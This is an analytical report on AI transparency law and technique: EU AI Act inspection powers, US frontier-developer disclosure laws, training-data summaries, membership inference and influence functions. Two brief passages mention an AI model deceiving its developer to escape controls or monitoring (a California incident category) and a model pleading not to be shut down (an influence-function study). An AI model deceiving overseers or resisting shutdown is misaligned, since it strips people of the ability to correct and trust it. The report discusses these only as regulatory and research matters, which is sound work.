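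These checks are practical, and Buscemi and colleagues don't present them as exhaustive. But a scoring system could pass the explanation check by using a well-known technique that gives the wrong reasons, because the check doesn't compare the explanation with the model. If the European standards adopt similar checks, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity without showing that its explanations are faithful.

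### Public reports by frontier developers

American states have taken a different approach to the largest developers, requiring them to make much of the information public. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about the risks.

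Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks but gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws requires a developer to explain how its model works inside, and a framework can rely entirely on tests of behaviour. One kind of incident in the California law involves a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such an incident may be difficult to recognise from behaviour alone, because a developer that saw only the model's answers might miss a successful deception.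 The law requires developers to report these incidents, but does not require them to have tools for looking inside the model to find them.

How much developers disclose in practice is the subject of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run. They score each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover the resources behind a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company earns a point for each indicator that its disclosures satisfy. In the edition of December 2025, the 13 companies averaged about 40 points:

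| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average in the previous edition, in May 2024, was 58. The indicators and the set of companies have changed since then, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. The spread of scores within one edition is better evidence of secrecy, because IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business.

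The index measures what developers publish, so it can't be used to judge whether they comply with the EU's rules. A developer could give the AI Office a complete Annex XI file and still score 14, because the file is confidential. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone, including IBM, can explain why a model produced a particular answer.

### What inspectors can obtain

Documentation contains what the provider chose to write. An authority that doubts it needs access to something that the provider did not write for the purpose. The Act grants such access in several places, on different terms:

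| Provision | Authority | Subject | What it can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74(12) | National authority | High-risk systems | Documentation and the data sets used in development | Necessary for its tasks |
| Article 74(13) | National authority | High-risk systems | Source code | Needed to assess conformity, after other checks have failed or proved insufficient |
| Article 75a(6) | AI Office | Mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Access to the system and explanations of it | None beyond the limits of its remit |
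| Article 92 | AI Office | General-purpose models | Access to the model, including source code | Documents are insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |

The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. This definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act.

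For the bank's scoring model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, it will be able to obtain the supplier's training data without first showing that the documents are inadequate, but source code only as a last resort. These powers will be of little use until December 2027, when the high-risk requirements start to apply to credit scoring.

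Source code may also be the wrong thing to request. The code of a machine-learning system describes how to train and run a model, while the learned weights usually sit in a separate file. A supervisor with the code but not the weights would know that the scoring system adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, but couldn't see the trees themselves. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, though the supervisor could argue that they count as part of the code, or rely on its general power under EU product law to demand technical data. Annex VII expressly lets independent assessors see a trained model and its relevant parameters when nothing else suffices, but credit scoring doesn't go through independent assessment.

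The Omnibus added Article 75a, which gives the AI Office broader powers over a narrower set of systems. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chat assistant, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The first group has exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure and some that financial institutions provide. The bank's chatbot is not covered because different firms made the chatbot and the model. If the bank had bought the chatbot from the model's developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but the bank would still answer to a national authority.

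Within that remit, Article 75a(6) lets the office order companies to give it "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The Commission already has a similar power over the databases and algorithms of very large platforms under the Digital Services Act. The office can also enter premises, question staff, order a company to preserve data, and appoint outside experts and auditors. Companies that don't comply with an order to supply information face penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

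The Act doesn't define "explanations" here. An engineer's account of how the company trained its model would seem to qualify, and so might a feature attribution for one answer. But the office can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, and can impose daily penalties to compel correct answers during an inspection. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it presents an untested post-hoc explanation as the true reason for an output. It would be safer to state which method it used and how unreliable that method is known to be.

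The AI Office would normally begin by requesting documents and further information under *Article 91*. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the general-purpose model itself if these aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk. That article mentions access through a programming interface and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details in July 2026 and went much further.

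Under that regulation, the Commission may request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access "to inspect and modify the system state" while someone interacts with the model. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the phrase most naturally includes the numbers that a model computes between receiving a question and answering it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability inspect and modify these numbers when they read an intermediate value, change it and see whether the answer changes. The Commission may have as much access as the provider's own employees. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider doesn't learn which tests the evaluators ran.

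Article 75(3), which Springlex reproduces, lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help when it is investigating a high-risk system built on someone else's general-purpose model and can't get the information it needs about the model. The Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

### Explanations in place of visibility

Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada, writing while the Act was still a draft, argued that its idea of transparency was fundamentally flawed. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the thing itself, from communication, in which the holder of a secret tells them about it. Minutes of a meeting are disclosure, while a press release about the meeting is communication. In their view, what the Act calls transparency is mostly communication.

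Their argument is roughly that a right to explanations could leave outsiders seeing less than before. The company that built a model usually also builds the tool that explains it. Different tools, or the same tool with different settings, can give different reasons for one decision. The company decides which reasons to show, and it has an interest in showing ones that look lawful. Recipients can't check them because they can't see the model. Once regulators accept the explanation as transparency, the company also has a good argument for keeping the model secret, because it can claim that people already understand it.

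They add that secrecy continues after an authority gets involved. Officials who obtain data or code must keep it confidential, so journalists, researchers and parliaments can't examine the same evidence. Authorities with few specialists will mostly inspect what others point out to them, and under the draft it was usually the provider who did so. Their remedies include having public bodies disclose more about the systems they use, refuse to buy secret models, and prefer models that people can read directly.

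The final Act addresses a few of these objections. People can now complain to an authority, which gives the authority a source of warnings besides the provider, and some deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. The objection about who writes the explanation still applies. In the bank's case, the supplier chooses the method that produces the five factors on the loan officer's screen, and neither the officer nor the applicant can check those factors against the model.

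The best reply is that experts can be given confidential access to the model. An evaluator who holds the weights and can alter the model's state doesn't depend on the company's account, so this access is disclosure in their sense, even though only a few people have it. Confidentiality may also make fuller disclosure possible, because a developer that would fight in court against publishing its weights has less reason to resist showing them to a few experts bound to secrecy. The European Commission requires these experts to be independent, and when appointing them it considers any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous year.

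This reply answers the charge of self-serving explanations better than the charge of secrecy. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance under Article 75c, so the public would learn the outcome of a case, but it couldn't review the evidence and would have to trust the experts instead of the company. This is an improvement because the experts don't profit from the model, but Busuioc, Curtin and Almada wanted outsiders to be able to check the authorities too.

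Expert access also reveals more about some models than others. An expert with the three hundred weights of a logistic regression could recompute the refused applicant's score and check within an hour whether the five factors on the screen were the right ones. With the weights of a large language model, the same expert could run many more experiments than an outsider but might still be unable to say why the chatbot quoted the wrong fee. The European Commission can order a provider to give access to the model, but what its experts can establish depends on their methods for interpreting it and on whether findings about a model's internal circuits are strong enough to serve as evidence.

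## Summaries of training data

Most of the documentation that the AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models stays confidential. The main exception is a summary of the training data, which Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish even if they release the model openly.

Suppose a financial journalist believes that the language model behind the bank's chatbot was trained on her articles, one of which lists the bank's 2023 fees. She might want to know what material the model was trained on, or whether it included her articles. If the chatbot quotes the 2023 fee to a customer, she and the bank might both want to know whether her article is the reason. The law in the EU and California only requires a training-data summary to describe what was in the data, and most published summaries give little detail even on that. People often expect these summaries to help with all three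 questions.

### What the EU template requires

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary and leaves the details to a template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a different level of detail for each source of data:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
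| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider scraped | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
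| Output of other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market; some information about others |
| Anything else | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Providers give the total amount of data only in broad ranges, and the middle range for text is one billion to ten trillion tokens. They don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

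These gaps are deliberate, because recital 107 calls for the Commission to take account of trade secrets. Disclosure requirements are lightest for licensed data, on the grounds that the rightsholders signed the contracts and so already know their work is being used. That is reasonable for a newspaper group, but less so for the journalist if her publisher licensed its archive without telling her.

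The list of scraped domains looks like the most useful entry for a rightsholder. Providers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list would probably include a national newspaper but not a personal website. For unlisted domains, the European Commission only recommends that providers answer rightsholders who ask.

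The list also covers only sites that the provider scraped itself or had scraped on its behalf. Many developers get web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, which the template treats as a public dataset. A provider can therefore name Common Crawl without listing any of the domains in it.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027. If the provider of an older model can't recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, it must state and justify the gap. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that providers might present new releases as updates of old models to stretch this grace period. The template somewhat limits the benefit of doing so, since a provider that trains a model further on new data must update the summary at least every six months if the new data changes the summary's content.

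The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fines as for breaches of Article 50. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It will check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether a particular work was in the data.

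### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, with no extra time for older ones. It lists twelve topics, which *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights.

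The copyright question is more direct than anything in the EU template, but the journalist learns very little from a truthful "yes", because almost any large collection of web text contains copyrighted work. California's AB 2013 doesn't require a list of domains. It also doesn't set its own penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and amounts to taking its property by making it reveal trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which US courts let states require more easily than other speech.

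In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The judge criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", in an order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. It will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the company has to comply with the law until then.

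The trade-secret argument looks weak, because xAI has already published a disclosure that names only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. The vagueness argument is better, since the law requires a "high-level summary" without specifying how much detail that means. Popular AI reports that an appeal judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. California's lawyers have defended the law by stressing how little detail it requires. If they win on that basis, the state will find it harder to demand more detail later.

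### What a rightsholder can learn from published summaries

Large developers were slow to publish summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found four EU summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

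OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. The journalist could learn from it that OpenAI used more than ten trillion tokens of text, that some came from Common Crawl, and that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot. She can search her website's server logs for that name and block the crawler from now on.

She would learn much less about the past. Common Crawl is published in dated editions, and she could look up her own pages in each, but OpenAI doesn't state which editions it used. It gives its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023, so either some of this material came from an older crawler not named in the summary, or the dates refer to something other than OpenAI's own crawling. The template has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the provider has licensed data commercially,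 but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that.

The template requires the top 10% of domains, but OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, including "community and general-interest sites". The Commission's notice refers to a list of domain names and gives "example.com" as the format, so its mention of a summary in "narrative form" is hard to accept as a defence of OpenAI's approach. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab found no information about scraped domains in the summary from Anthropic, which Reddit is suing for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

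The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, is much better. Blankvoort and colleagues gave it the highest marks of the five early documents, including full marks on public datasets. The Apertus developers trained the models only on openly available data and released the scripts they used to prepare it. With enough storage and some technical help, the journalist could rebuild the data and search for her name.

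Bria AI, which makes an image generator, reports that it trained only on licensed data. Its summary also earned high marks, mostly because the marks measure how well a provider answers the template's questions, and the template requires little information about licensed data. An illustrator who sells through a picture agency couldn't tell from the summary whether that agency had supplied Bria.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) makes the broader complaint that the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden even when developers publish what the law requires. The EU template deliberately protects the details of how providers curate their data. A developer's quality filter might have removed all of the journalist's articles after its crawler collected them, and the completed template would not show it.

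### Finding out whether a work was in the data

If the journalist sues, she will have to prove that the developer used her work, because the burden of proof stays with rightsholders (*AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, Law Society of Ireland). If the developer won't show her the training data, she can only look for traces of her work in the model.

*Membership inference* tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most tests start from the model's *loss* on the text, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss on an article suggests that the model was trained on it. But a table of bank fees in standard wording will have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on that particular table, because the wording is predictable. More refined tests therefore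 compare the loss with that of another model, or use only the loss on the most surprising words.

Researchers usually score such tests by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the test rates a random text from the training data as more likely to have been included than a random text that wasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Tests of whether a document was in the training data work poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) reports that several such tests barely beat guessing in most settings, on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. The paper gives two main reasons. Developers use so much text that they typically train the model on each document only about once, which leaves a faint trace. Documents outside the training data also share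 many phrases with documents inside it, which blurs the distinction between the two.

Stronger tests help only somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without, to measure the text's effect. The test's AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, on models of up to a billion parameters. The journalist also couldn't afford to run this test on a commercial model.

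Some earlier successes were artefacts of the benchmarks, in which researchers had often used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that simple classifiers could beat the published tests on such benchmarks without using the model, for example by looking for dates in the text.

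A deeper problem with using membership inference in court is that measuring how often a test wrongly finds that a model was trained on an article requires the same model trained without that article, and nobody outside the developer can make one. Zhang, Das and colleagues make this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) and describe kinds of evidence that avoid the problem.

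One way to check whether a work was in the training data is to get the model to reproduce it, since a long word-for-word match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to continue a passage correctly for 50 tokens more than half the time. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced from simple prompts, ruling out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity. But the models Cooper and colleagues tested hadn't memorised most of the books. The method works best for famous texts that appear many times in the data, so it isn't much help with less famous works, such as an article about bank fees.

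Another method is to set a trap in advance. The journalist could generate 1,000 random strings of words, pick one at random, and hide it on her website. If a model later assigns that string the highest probability of the 1,000, the odds of this happening by luck are one in 1,000. But a single hidden string usually affects the model too little to detect. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, repeated 100-token strings 1,000 times in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and reached an AUC of only 0.75. Developers also routinely remove repeated text, which could remove these traps.

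Large rightsholders can do better by pooling many weak signals. Suppose a newspaper pairs each of 1,000 published articles with a similar one that it never published. If a test picks the published article in 550 of the pairs, that is 50 more than expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 16, so the z-score is 3.2, and chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in 1,000 tries. Maini, Jia and colleagues developed a more elaborate version in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). They correctly distinguished training sets from held-out sets across the sections of a large public corpus, without false positives. The unpublished articles have to resemble the published ones closely. Rejected drafts, for example, might be worse written, and the test would then detect the difference in quality rather than whether the model was trained on the published articles.

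### Tracing an output back to training data

Even proof that the 2023 article was in the data wouldn't show that it caused the chatbot's wrong answer. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the article and see whether the answer changes. For a large model, testing just one article this way would take months and a great deal of money.

*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Write L(z) for the loss on the training example z, here the article, and L(test) for the loss on the output in question, here the wrong fee. Assume that training stopped where the average training loss is lowest, so that its slope is zero in every direction. The calculation then goes as follows:

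1. Give z a little extra weight, ε, in training. The slope is now ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each parameter.
2. The parameters shift until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on how sharply the training loss curves, which is the information in H, the matrix of its second derivatives. The shift is −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
3. Multiply the shift by ∇L(test), which lists how the loss on the output changes with each parameter.

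Per unit of added weight, the loss on the output therefore changes by about

−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative number means the article made the wrong fee more likely. In a model with a single parameter, where ∇L(test) is 1, ∇L(z) is 2 and H is 4, the influence is −1 × ¼ × 2, or −0.5. If there are 1,000 training examples, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so removing z should raise the loss on the output by about 0.0005.

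H is difficult to use because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has 64 quintillion entries, and storing them at two bytes each would take about 128 million terabytes. Inverting H would be harder still, and it may not have a usable inverse, because developers stop training large networks before the loss reaches a true minimum. Researchers therefore replace H with a matrix that can be inverted, and then approximate that matrix.

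Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with two matrices of 17 million each. The method let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They also looked for the training texts that most influenced a model's plea not to be shut down. For a small model, these texts mostly shared words with the plea, while for the largest model they shared themes, such as survival.

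Covering all the training data is a separate difficulty, because the formula needs ∇L(z) for every candidate text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this for an 8-billion-parameter model and its full 160 billion tokens of training text in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 60 times as much text.

Chang and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary keyword-based search of the training data. Their method was better at finding texts that changed the model's predictions, while the search was better at finding texts that stated the fact in question. The journalist's article could easily state the fee but have little effect on the chatbot's predictions. If forty websites copied the 2023 fees, removing her article alone would change almost nothing, even if all forty had copied from her.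 An influence score close to zero would then be correct, but she could still fairly say that the chatbot got the fee from her.

The accuracy of the scores is also uncertain. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) write in *MAGIC* that existing estimates for large models often correlate only weakly with the measured effect of removing the data and retraining. Their method comes much closer, but it has to work back through every step of the training run, and they tested it on far smaller runs than those behind commercial chatbots. The evidence doesn't yet support telling a court that a particular article caused a particular answer from a commercial model.

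### Checking a summary from outside

At most, these methods could let an outsider catch a false statement in a provider's summary, but they couldn't confirm that the summary is complete. If a developer claims to have trained an image generator only on licensed pictures, and the generator reproduces an unlicensed photograph almost exactly, the copy is evidence against the claim. Pooled membership tests could provide similar evidence about a large archive, but only if outsiders can see the probabilities the model gives to words, which many commercial services hide or restrict.

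Vague summaries can't be checked this way. If GPT-6 Astra reproduced one of the journalist's articles in full, that would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that it used publicly available data and "general web content". A list of domains would be specific enough for her to test, which is a good reason for the AI Office to insist on one.

Outsiders can't use influence functions to find out what a model was trained on. Calculating them requires the model's weights, which most leading developers keep secret, and a collection of training texts to compare. Even with the weights of an open model, the formula can't show that a text was in the data. It estimates what would happen if a text counted slightly more in training, so it returns a number even for an article that the developer never used.

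Server logs are a simpler tool but often a better one. Uuk reports that developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to telling rightsholders which crawlers they use and notifying them of changes. A site owner who finds a request for a page from GPTBot in her logs knows that OpenAI collected the page, but not whether it trained on it. The logs won't help if a developer got the page from Common Crawl or another third party.

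The AI Office, unlike outsiders, can ask for the developer's records and compare them with the summary. This needs auditors more than interpretability researchers. If the Office obtained 3,000 passages of equal length, drawn at random from the training data, and found none from pirated books, it could be about 95% confident that such books made up less than 0.1% of the text. But 0.1% of ten trillion tokens is enough for about 100,000 novels, so the auditors would also need to search the data for particular collections they suspect it contains. The European Commission has ruled out checking work by work, but searching for a known library of pirated books is a much smaller job.

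## Helping the organisation that uses a system interpret its output

The bank's loan officer must decide what to do about a score on the screen, and a public summary of training data is little help with that. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act address this problem. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Article 13 does not ban deep neural networks and other opaque models from high-risk uses, but for a system like the bank's it probably requires more than accuracy figures.

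### What the bank must receive

The European Commission's *Article 13* contains a duty about design and a duty about paperwork. The provider must design the system so that its operation is sufficiently transparent, and must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. These are the items in the instructions that matter most to a loan officer:

| Item in Article 13(3) | What the provider must describe | Qualifier |
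|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy and limits** | | |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None |
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | None |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances of use that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
| (b)(v) | Performance for particular people or groups | "When appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) | Input data, and relevant facts about the training and test data | "When appropriate" |
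| **Explanation** | | |
| (b)(iv) | The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | "Where applicable" |
| (b)(vii) | Information that lets the deployer interpret the output | "Where applicable" |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | None |

Schnurr suggests basing the instructions on model cards, short standard documents that many developers already publish about a model's uses, limits, training and test results. A card for the bank would also have to cover the rest of the system, such as how the software turns the model's estimate into a recommendation.

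In point (b)(iv), "where applicable" most naturally means that a provider must describe its system's ability to produce explanations only if the system has that ability. If the provider builds a screen showing the five factors that most raised an applicant's risk, the instructions must cover it, but this point doesn't oblige the provider to build one.

The same words in point (b)(vii) are harder to use as an excuse. Article 13(1) requires, without any qualifier, that every high-risk system let deployers interpret its output, so a supplier can hardly argue that interpretation doesn't apply to a credit score. The words probably excuse a supplier when the rest of the instructions already make the output's meaning clear.

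Article 13(1) is also flexible because it requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", which depends on what providers and deployers need to meet their obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter. For the bank, those obligations include following the instructions, monitoring the system and assigning competent people to oversee it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

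### The argument that the Act bans opaque models

The argument for a ban has three premises:

1. Deployers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's outputs.
2. Interpreting an output requires knowing why the model produced it.
3. Deep neural networks do not reveal why they produce their outputs.

If all three premises are true, nobody can lawfully sell a deep network for a high-risk use. The first premise restates Article 13(1). The third is roughly right about a network on its own, although post-hoc explanations are meant to address this. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether interpreting an output requires knowing why the model produced it. The bank's score is a good test case for that question.

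Suppose the score is the model's estimate of the chance that an applicant will default within a year, and the refused applicant's score is 14%. According to the instructions, the model is well calibrated, meaning that its percentages match what happens: of the past borrowers it scored at around 14%, about 14% defaulted. Suppose also that the bank earns €600 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €5,400 on a default. The expected result of lending to this applicant is then

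0.86 × €600 − 0.14 × €5,400 = −€240

The bank breaks even at a score of 10%, so the officer has a sound reason to refuse.

Error rates also help the officer interpret the score. Suppose the provider tested the model on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 60 defaulted. The model scored 150 of the 1,000 above 10%, and 36 of those 150 defaulted. About three-quarters of the people above the cut-off therefore repaid. An officer who knows this will take the applicant's score to mean that she is too risky to be profitable, rather than that she won't repay. The officer can reach this correct interpretation without knowing why the model gave the applicant 14%, just as people can interpret a 70% chance of rain without knowing any meteorology.

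The officer needs to know where the figures stop being reliable. An overall default rate of 14% could combine 10% among long-standing residents with 22% among recent arrivals, so the item on performance for particular groups matters. A bank can also only learn whether people repay by lending to them, so its test results are little evidence of how the system performs on the kinds of applicants it has always refused. A provider can find and report both problems without looking inside the model.

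Schnurr reads Article 13 in much this way, arguing that information about performance, limits and risks can usually make outputs interpretable enough, and that a provider needs explanation methods only where it can't reduce a particular risk any other way. Schnurr also suggests telling the user how uncertain the model is about each output, which may sometimes help more than an explanation. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in a lenient reading, were among the supporters of the project behind this analysis. Two public regulators also supported it, and the calibration example doesn't depend on who makes the argument.

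Other parts of the Act also suggest that Article 13 doesn't ban deep networks. One high-risk use is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, and modern systems for this are almost all deep networks. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It doesn't require the system to give reasons for the match. If Article 13 banned deep networks, this verification rule would apply to almost nothing.

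The drafting history supports the same conclusion. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed an amendment to Article 13 that would have required providers to use all available state-of-the-art technical means to make outputs interpretable, so that deployers could explain decisions to the people affected. The final Act omits this requirement.

### The best case for a stricter reading

The strict reading is more persuasive without the ban, when it is based on the loan officer's job. Article 14 requires that the officer be able to override the score "in any particular situation". To do so sensibly, the officer needs a reason to think that this applicant differs from others with the same score. Calibration doesn't provide that reason, because it describes groups of applicants.

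Suppose the applicant has a short credit history because she recently moved from another country, where she repaid several loans. If the short history raised her score to 14%, the officer has a good reason to override it, but if her existing debts raised it, the foreign loans matter much less. The officer can't learn from a calibration table which of the two raised the score.

Reasons would also help the officer find mistakes in the file, such as a wrong income. The officer can't check all three hundred of the model's inputs, but knowing which ones raised the score would narrow the search.

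The text gives this reading some support. Point (b)(ii) already covers accuracy, so the separate items on explanation ought to add something. Schnurr notes that recital 72 gives the opacity and complexity of certain systems as the reason for the rule, and that it calls for deployers to understand how a system works. Article 13(1) also imposes a duty on how systems are designed, which suggests that a good manual can't always make up for an opaque system.

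The bank may well need reasons from the model to explain the refusal to the applicant, but this is a weaker argument. Article 13(1) ties the degree of transparency to obligations in Section 3, and the applicant's right to an explanation is outside that section, in Article 86. The Parliament's amendment would have connected the two.

For credit scoring, then, the officer should probably receive some account of what drove an individual score. This doesn't rule out opaque models. Article 14 refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which people would hardly need if every permitted model were simple enough to read directly. A supplier could sell the bank a deep network with a post-hoc explanation, as long as the explanation is reliable enough for the officer to act on.

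### Guidance and draft standards

The European Commission planned to publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements in 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The draft it released in May covered only which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on compliance was to follow.

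Spain's AI supervisory agency gives more detailed guidance and leans towards the strict reading. AESIA (2025) defines a transparent system as one that everybody who creates or interacts with it can fully understand, a far stricter standard than Article 13's "sufficiently transparent". The agency warns in its guide that a provider may have to discard black-box models and use ones that people can read directly. It classes "decision forests" as black boxes along with neural networks, so the bank's supplier would presumably have to justify using boosted trees.

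The guide works through two examples, a system that grants financial aid to families and an insulin pump. In both, it chooses decision trees and linear regression and rules out neural networks, on the grounds that the extra accuracy might not matter much, while the loss of transparency would. This trade-off could favour a neural network where the gain in accuracy was large. AESIA describes its guide as non-binding and its examples as illustrative.

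AESIA recommends that deployers be able to compare the system's decisions on similar families and check that they are consistent. This would be useful under either reading. A bank could do the same with similar applicants without knowing anything about the model's internals.

Panigutti and colleagues, whose work Schnurr discusses, reached the opposite conclusion from AESIA. They found that the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act did not require explanation methods, and they saw documentation and human oversight as the main safeguards. Several of them worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but their paper does not bind the Commission.

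The European standards bodies now have separate drafts on transparency and on human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, as providing terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector. The oversight draft, prEN 18229-3 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), has clauses on helping designated people interpret outputs, on training material for them and on testing for automation bias. None of its clause headings concerns which types of model a provider may use. The draft seems to favour checking how well people oversee a system, whatever kind of model it uses.

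The draft standard's wording may still change, since DIN was collecting public comments until 7 October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated later that month, reports that only the quality management standard had come out by then. A supplier that wants the legal protection of a harmonised standard for Article 13 or 14 therefore has to wait.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

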